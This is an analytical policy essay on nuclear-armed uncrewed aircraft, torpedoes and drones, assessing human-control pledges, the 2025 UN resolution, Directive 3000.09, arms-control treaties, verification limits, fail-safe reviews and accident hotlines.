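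The May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan is a partial test. India deliberately fired BrahMos missiles at Pakistan during what Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* calls the most serious crisis between the two countries in decades. The Week's *Did BrahMos attack on Nur Khan set off nuclear alarms in Pakistan?* (2025) reports that Rana Sanaullah, an aide to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the military had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether a missile heading for the Nur Khan airbase carried a nuclear warhead. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, and the two sides agreed to a ceasefire after four days.

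This is evidence that leaders can hold back under pressure. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because Pakistan was already expecting conventional strikes and had a familiar explanation for the missile. It would have had no such explanation for a lone nuclear bomber over its capital. Sanaullah's figure may also be too low, because he is a politician with an interest in portraying India as reckless.

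Even a longer record would leave the chance of war very uncertain. Suppose historians agreed on ten serious accidents during nuclear crises, none of which led to war. By the same 95% standard as the rule of three, and assuming the cases were independent and similar, the chance of war could still be as high as 26% per accident. With only three such cases, it could be as high as 63%. None of the cases here involved a nuclear-armed craft flying over a rival with nobody aboard, so the record puts no upper limit on the chance of war from that kind of accident.

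## Testing the rules meant to keep a human in charge

Nobody can put a reliable limit on the chance of war once a nuclear-armed craft has strayed, so rules that would keep it from straying matter a great deal. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have declared in some form that humans will control their nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these declarations concern a machine that decides to attack. Few clearly cover an aircraft that has lost its radio link or has a broken part, and none forbids putting nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft.

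### The pledges

The United States, Britain and France made the most detailed pledge, in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in every action "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Britain had already promised that, however it uses AI, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, collects the joint pledge and later statements.

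In its October 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the Trump administration promised a human in the loop "in all cases" but left out the words about critical actions. Read strictly, the older wording requires a person at every critical step, while one person somewhere in the process could satisfy the newer wording. The words may have been cut only for brevity.

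Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed in November 2024 that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account that Lin quotes adds the words "instead of AI". The statement was something of a breakthrough because China had not joined the Western pledge. However, it covers only the decision to use the weapons. Kimball (2026) complains in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that the major nuclear powers have held no sustained talks on how each would put the principle into practice.

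Congress wrote a version of the human-control rule into Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons. A president cannot drop a statute as easily as a policy paper, but "should not" is weaker than a prohibition, and the provision covers only AI.

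Russia told the 2026 conference that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its top leaders. It accepts human control of weapons that use AI as an important constraint but opposes putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because, it argues, the phrase has no clear legal definition. China said in a November 2025 white paper that people must bear the final responsibility and control every relevant weapons system "to prevent unauthorized actions". India's foreign secretary gave a similar assurance in February 2026. Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

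The Arms Control Association lists no such statement from Israel or North Korea. A 2022 North Korean law instead provides that if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately". "Automatically" may well mean that officers have standing orders, since no public evidence shows that a computer would launch the strike. The wording is still worrying because North Korea claims to have a nuclear underwater drone.

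### What happened at the United Nations

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, which Mexico proposed, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. In the General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), member states demand human control and oversight of nuclear command and communications systems, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". They also urge nuclear states to publish policies confirming that systems with AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

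The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that every nuclear weapons state voted against or abstained, so China must have abstained.

Three of the nine opponents had made almost the same promise in 2022, and the resolution takes note of their words. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American delegation's fear that a companion resolution on military AI in general would be a step towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control of a critical technology. The delegation may have had the same worry about the nuclear resolution, which also goes further than the 2022 pledge by urging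 states to tell international forums voluntarily, within the limits of national security, how they keep humans in control. A General Assembly resolution of this kind binds nobody, so these governments were presumably less concerned about the request itself than about what it might lead to.

The 2026 NPT review conference did no better, ending in New York on 22 May after four weeks without an agreed document, the third such failure in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) traces the deadlock largely to a quarrel between the United States and Iran over a sentence on Iran's nuclear programme. InDepthNews reports that negotiators had already deleted the draft's language on AI in nuclear command, which only Russia had opposed in earlier versions. A deal on Iran would therefore not have produced a rule on AI in nuclear command. The next review conference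 is in 2031.

States without nuclear weapons continue to call for human control of these weapons. On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons urged all nuclear-armed states to maintain such control, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting. Two weeks earlier, separate UN talks on autonomous weapons had left open whether any future rules would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

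### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is less famous than these pledges but more useful. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, applies to weapons in general. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most weapons that would choose their own targets before the armed forces develop or field them, though the deputy defence secretary can waive that review when the military need is urgent.

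The directive also says that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform loses its communications, it must not select and attack a target that an authorised person has not already selected. This rule might not stop the imagined bomber from attacking a target that planners put in its mission file before take-off. A lawyer for the programme could argue that a human had selected the target and that the aircraft was only finishing its task.

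One of the directive's stated aims is to reduce failures that could lead to an unintended attack, and it lists software errors and degraded communications among their causes. It therefore comes closer than any of the nuclear pledges to covering all three kinds of machine decision. But it binds only the American military, and a later administration can rewrite it without congressional approval. Kimball says the current administration wants to speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons.

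### Rules, defaults and faults

The table shows how far each commitment reaches. None of them keeps nuclear weapons off craft without crews.

| Commitment | Attack by a programmed rule | Default after lost contact | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Excluded | Unclear | No provision |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Excluded | Unclear | No provision |
| US defence act, fiscal 2025 | Contrary to policy if AI is involved | Covered at most if AI is involved | Covered at most if AI is involved |
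| Directive 3000.09 | Subject to senior review | No new targets, but perhaps stored ones | Design and testing must reduce the risk |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Excluded, but not binding | Probably excluded, but not binding | Concern about AI malfunctions, no standard |
| Russian report, 2026 | Probably excluded | Unclear | General oversight only |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Excluded | Probably excluded | General aim of preventing unauthorised actions |

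Even a pledge that clearly forbids decisions by rule may not achieve much. Lin imagines a chain of command with no humans in it that runs from satellite and radar data to a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader still decides, so the state has kept its promise, but the leader knows only what the machine has reported. Lin adds that nobody has settled whether "the loop" includes assessing early warnings or only giving the final order.

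A default is harder to classify, because officials could describe it as a human decision made in advance. An engineer wrote the instruction to continue the mission, a commander approved it and perhaps a president signed it. British practice gives this argument some support. Britain evidently considers the prime minister's sealed letters to submarine captains compatible with political control "at all times", so the phrase cannot require a live connection between the leader and the weapon.

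Unlike the bomber's program, a captain would still exercise judgement, but the British wording and most of the other pledges do not distinguish the two cases. A better pledge would require a person to order each step towards the use of a nuclear weapon at the time it is taken. This would rule out both the programmed attack and the fail-deadly default, whether or not the software counted as AI.

A timer that runs out after six hours is not AI by any usual definition, so the American statute does not cover it. The resolution's call for human control covers all nuclear command systems, but its sentence about machines that start decisions by themselves applies only to systems with AI. A government could comply with both AI clauses and still fly a bomber that attacks when its antenna freezes.

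No government can promise that a wire will never short-circuit, so technical faults are a matter for engineering standards, such as the Pentagon's surety rules and its limits on the probability of accidental detonation. An American uncrewed bomber would have to meet those standards, at least for its warhead. Other states publish much less about their own standards.

### The treaties

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian strategic weapons, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. Poseidon is a torpedo and Burevestnik is a ground-launched cruise missile, so neither fitted these categories. Either government could raise a "new kind" of strategic weapon in the treaty's joint commission, but only to discuss it. Russia maintained that the two weapons were outside the treaty.

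An uncrewed bomber might have been harder to keep outside the treaty. The treaty defined heavy bombers by their range and armament, so a long-range nuclear aircraft would probably have qualified with or without a crew. It would then have counted toward Russia's or America's limit, but the treaty would not have restricted its software.

New START expired in February 2026. Inspections had stopped in 2020, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023. Pugwash (2026), an international organisation of scientists concerned with disarmament, describes the expiry as the latest in a series of losses that have removed the main constraints on the two largest arsenals. The expiry had little direct effect on Poseidon and Burevestnik, because the treaty had never limited them. But the United States and Russia lost the forum where they could have discussed such weapons and a framework they might have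 extended to cover them.

Flatoff and Kimball report that Russia and China have urged the United States to consider a Russian proposal to respect the old limits for one more year. That would still leave Poseidon and Burevestnik uncounted. Kimball proposes that the five nuclear states in the NPT freeze their strategic launchers at current numbers, which he thinks satellites and other remote means could verify fairly easily. The freeze would cover these weapons only if negotiators agreed to count a submarine's Poseidon tubes and the Burevestnik launchers.

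Two much older treaties do more, although they restrict where weapons can be placed, not whether they have crews. The Seabed Treaty of 1971 forbids its parties, including Russia and the United States, to put nuclear weapons or their launchers on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from a coast. It would ban the reported seabed launcher for Poseidon in the open ocean but not in Russia's own coastal waters. It is less clear whether the treaty would ban a Poseidon that lay on the seabed without a launcher. Russia could compare it to a submarine, which is allowed to rest there, while a critic could compare it to a nuclear mine, which is banned.

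The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit, so it would prohibit deploying the satellite that the United States accuses Russia of developing. In April 2024 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban, but it remains bound by the treaty.

### What an inspector could see

Arms control has mostly dealt with things a satellite can photograph, such as silos, submarines and missile tests. Lin argues that limits on AI in nuclear forces would be fundamentally unverifiable. An inspector can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code running on it, and a determined state could disguise that code fairly easily. He expects verification to remain daunting even with highly intrusive inspections.

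A lost-link setting is especially hard to verify, because a technician could change it after the inspectors left. The owner could use a test flight to show that the aircraft turns back when it loses contact, but this would apply only to the program loaded that day. Similarly, a mathematical proof that the software never releases the bomb without a valid order can reassure the owner, who controls which program is loaded, but a rival can't know that the aircraft on patrol is running the proved program.

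Lin's argument is strong against promises about code but weaker against rules about physical features, such as whether the craft has a cockpit, a crew boards it, or it leaves its base with a nuclear weapon. Those who want enforceable limits would do better to start with rules about physical features.

### A ban on uninhabited nuclear platforms

Kahn proposed in 2022 that nuclear-armed states agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms, especially autonomous ones. A ban would need a definition that excludes ballistic missiles, since they have no crews either. The ban could, for example, forbid states from sending a nuclear weapon away from its base or carrier with nobody aboard until someone has ordered its use. This would allow an ordinary missile launch, and even a Poseidon that a submarine fired on a leader's order, but it would prohibit nuclear-armed drone bombers on patrol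 and nuclear torpedoes waiting at sea for an order.

The United States could adopt such a ban alone. According to Kahn, the Air Force has indicated that the B-21 will carry nuclear weapons only when a human is flying it. Congress could turn that intention into law with almost no loss of military capability, since the Air Force does not plan to do otherwise. An international ban would need Russia's agreement to have much effect, and North Korea's if the Haeil is real.

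Inspectors could check compliance with parts of the rules. A bomber built without a cockpit is easy to recognise. It is harder to tell whether an optionally crewed bomber has a crew aboard, because an empty cockpit looks much like an occupied one in a satellite photograph, though observers at its base could watch the crew board. Monitors could count Poseidons as sailors loaded them onto a submarine and again when it returned, but they would have trouble learning what happened during the voyage, and Russia would be very reluctant to let anyone count.

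The main difficulty is that the governments whose participation matters most have the strongest reasons to refuse. Kahn argued that her measures would not take away any existing capability, because no country then had machine learning in its nuclear-armed platforms. Russia is now preparing to put Poseidon on combat duty, and a state that doubts it could retaliate without such a weapon would be giving up something it sees as insurance. Banning only weapons that wait without a crew would require states to give up less than banning the weapons altogether, so it might have some chance of being accepted.

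### A joint declaration

Kahn thought a binding treaty unlikely and instead recommended a legally non-binding declaration by the five nuclear powers in the NPT. They would promise to require final human confirmation for any nuclear launch and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms. The governments could revise the declaration as technology changed. She thought it would be easy for them to accept because they already do most of what they would be promising.

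Later events support her on the principle but count against her view of how easily states would agree on it. All five states have since affirmed human control individually, and two have also done so jointly. Yet four of the five voted against a non-binding UN text on the subject, and Russia opposed the NPT language. The Biden administration's declaration on responsible military AI, which many governments have endorsed, originally included a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, but Kimball notes that the current version does not.

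Nobody could verify a declaration about software, as its supporters acknowledge, but it would have a political use. A state that programmed its bomber to attack on losing contact would be breaking a public promise, which its officers and engineers could cite when they objected. A vague declaration would risk giving governments credit for control they do not have. Including the sentence on uncrewed platforms would reduce this risk, because it is specific enough for a state to break visibly. Kahn's argument about existing practice is also now weakest for that part of the declaration.

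Kimball wants binding rules with more technical content. He proposes "firebreaks", automatic barriers that would block any step towards nuclear use without human approval, and a physical separation between AI for early warning and the authority to launch. He also proposes that a standing group of government experts receive regular reports on each state's use of AI in nuclear command. A physical barrier would protect against a bad rule, a default and many faults, because it would block the step whatever had caused it. The code that a person on the ground must give the warhead is one such barrier. But a state would have to open its command system, or even its warhead, to inspection to prove to a rival that the barrier existed, and this would reveal how to defeat the barrier.

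### Fail-safe reviews

A government can inspect its own software without solving the verification problem. Isabelle Williams's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to do so through fail-safe reviews, which it defines as "comprehensive, independent periodic reviews" meant to protect nuclear systems as far as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The United States held one in the early 1990s under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick.

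Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is too narrow a goal. AI may also shape the intelligence, warnings and options that the human sees, and may leave people so little time that they have to rely on it to keep up. She observes that developers of advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A review panel would therefore need both kinds of expert. She also warns that reviewers may no longer be able to assume that systems behave largely as designed or that engineers can test them adequately.

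For an uninhabited bomber, reviewers could read the release code, cut the radio link during a flight and look for a routine that several safeguards share. A country can do this without a rival's agreement and without showing foreign inspectors anything secret. This makes fail-safe reviews the most practical of the remedies, and they address defaults and faults, which the pledges mostly do not cover.

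However, these reviews have a serious weakness, which is that the government might want a fail-deadly default. Reviewers could report that a broken antenna would start a nuclear attack, and a leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate might keep the setting anyway. Even unwelcome findings about plain defects can take years to have any effect, as Sandia's warnings about older weapons did. A panel would have more influence if its findings went to legislators with security clearances and if an unresolved finding automatically grounded the craft.

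### Accident notification and hotlines

Washington and Moscow have had a direct communications line since 1963. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. Under that agreement, the weapon's owner must make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. France and Britain made similar agreements with the Soviet Union later in the 1970s, and India and Pakistan signed one on nuclear accidents in 2007.

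The 1971 agreement suits an uninhabited craft better than most newer documents do, because it applies whatever caused the accident. But its duty to disable the weapon would be hard to carry out. Operators who have lost contact with the craft can't command it to disable the weapon, and they may not know where to send a fighter. A state that took the agreement seriously would want its craft to disable the weapon by default.

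Notification also begins too late for a drone, because a bomber that has only stopped responding may not seem to pose a risk of detonation until it crosses a border. The two sides could agree to report any nuclear-armed uninhabited craft that has been out of contact for, say, thirty minutes, along with its last known position and programmed route. Neither side would have to inspect any software, and the rival could check the report against its own radar. But the owner would have to admit that part of its deterrent was missing and reveal roughly where it was, which would be hard to do in a crisis.

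A hotline helps only if someone uses it. India had a hotline to the Pakistani army in March 2022 but stayed silent for two days. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. China called it a civilian airship blown off course, while the United States called it a spy balloon and shot it down. China's defence minister then declined a call from his American counterpart. The balloon carried no weapon, but it was an uninhabited craft over another nuclear power's territory.

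Governments could reduce the delay by agreeing on a standard message in advance and letting the duty officer send it without asking a minister. Only pairs of rivals need to agree, and they can test the line every day. This is probably the easiest international measure to obtain, although it does nothing to prevent the accident.

### Questions for a programme

Without reading any code, an official or legislator can find out how much a programme leaves to the machine by asking these questions, which should have short answers.

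1. What does the craft do after one minute, one hour and one day without contact, and who approved each setting?
2. Can anything aboard arm or release the weapon without a signal that a person sends at the time?
3. By how many independent routes can operators recall the craft, and when did they last test each one with the others switched off?
4. Which single fault, such as a wrong clock or a loss of power, would defeat more than one safeguard?
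5. Who outside the programme has examined the release software, and can they keep the craft on the ground?
6. Who could change a fail-safe default to a fail-deadly one during a crisis, and how quickly?
7. If the craft strays, whom do the operators call, and what may they reveal without asking permission?
8. What can this craft do for deterrence that a crewed aircraft or submarine cannot?
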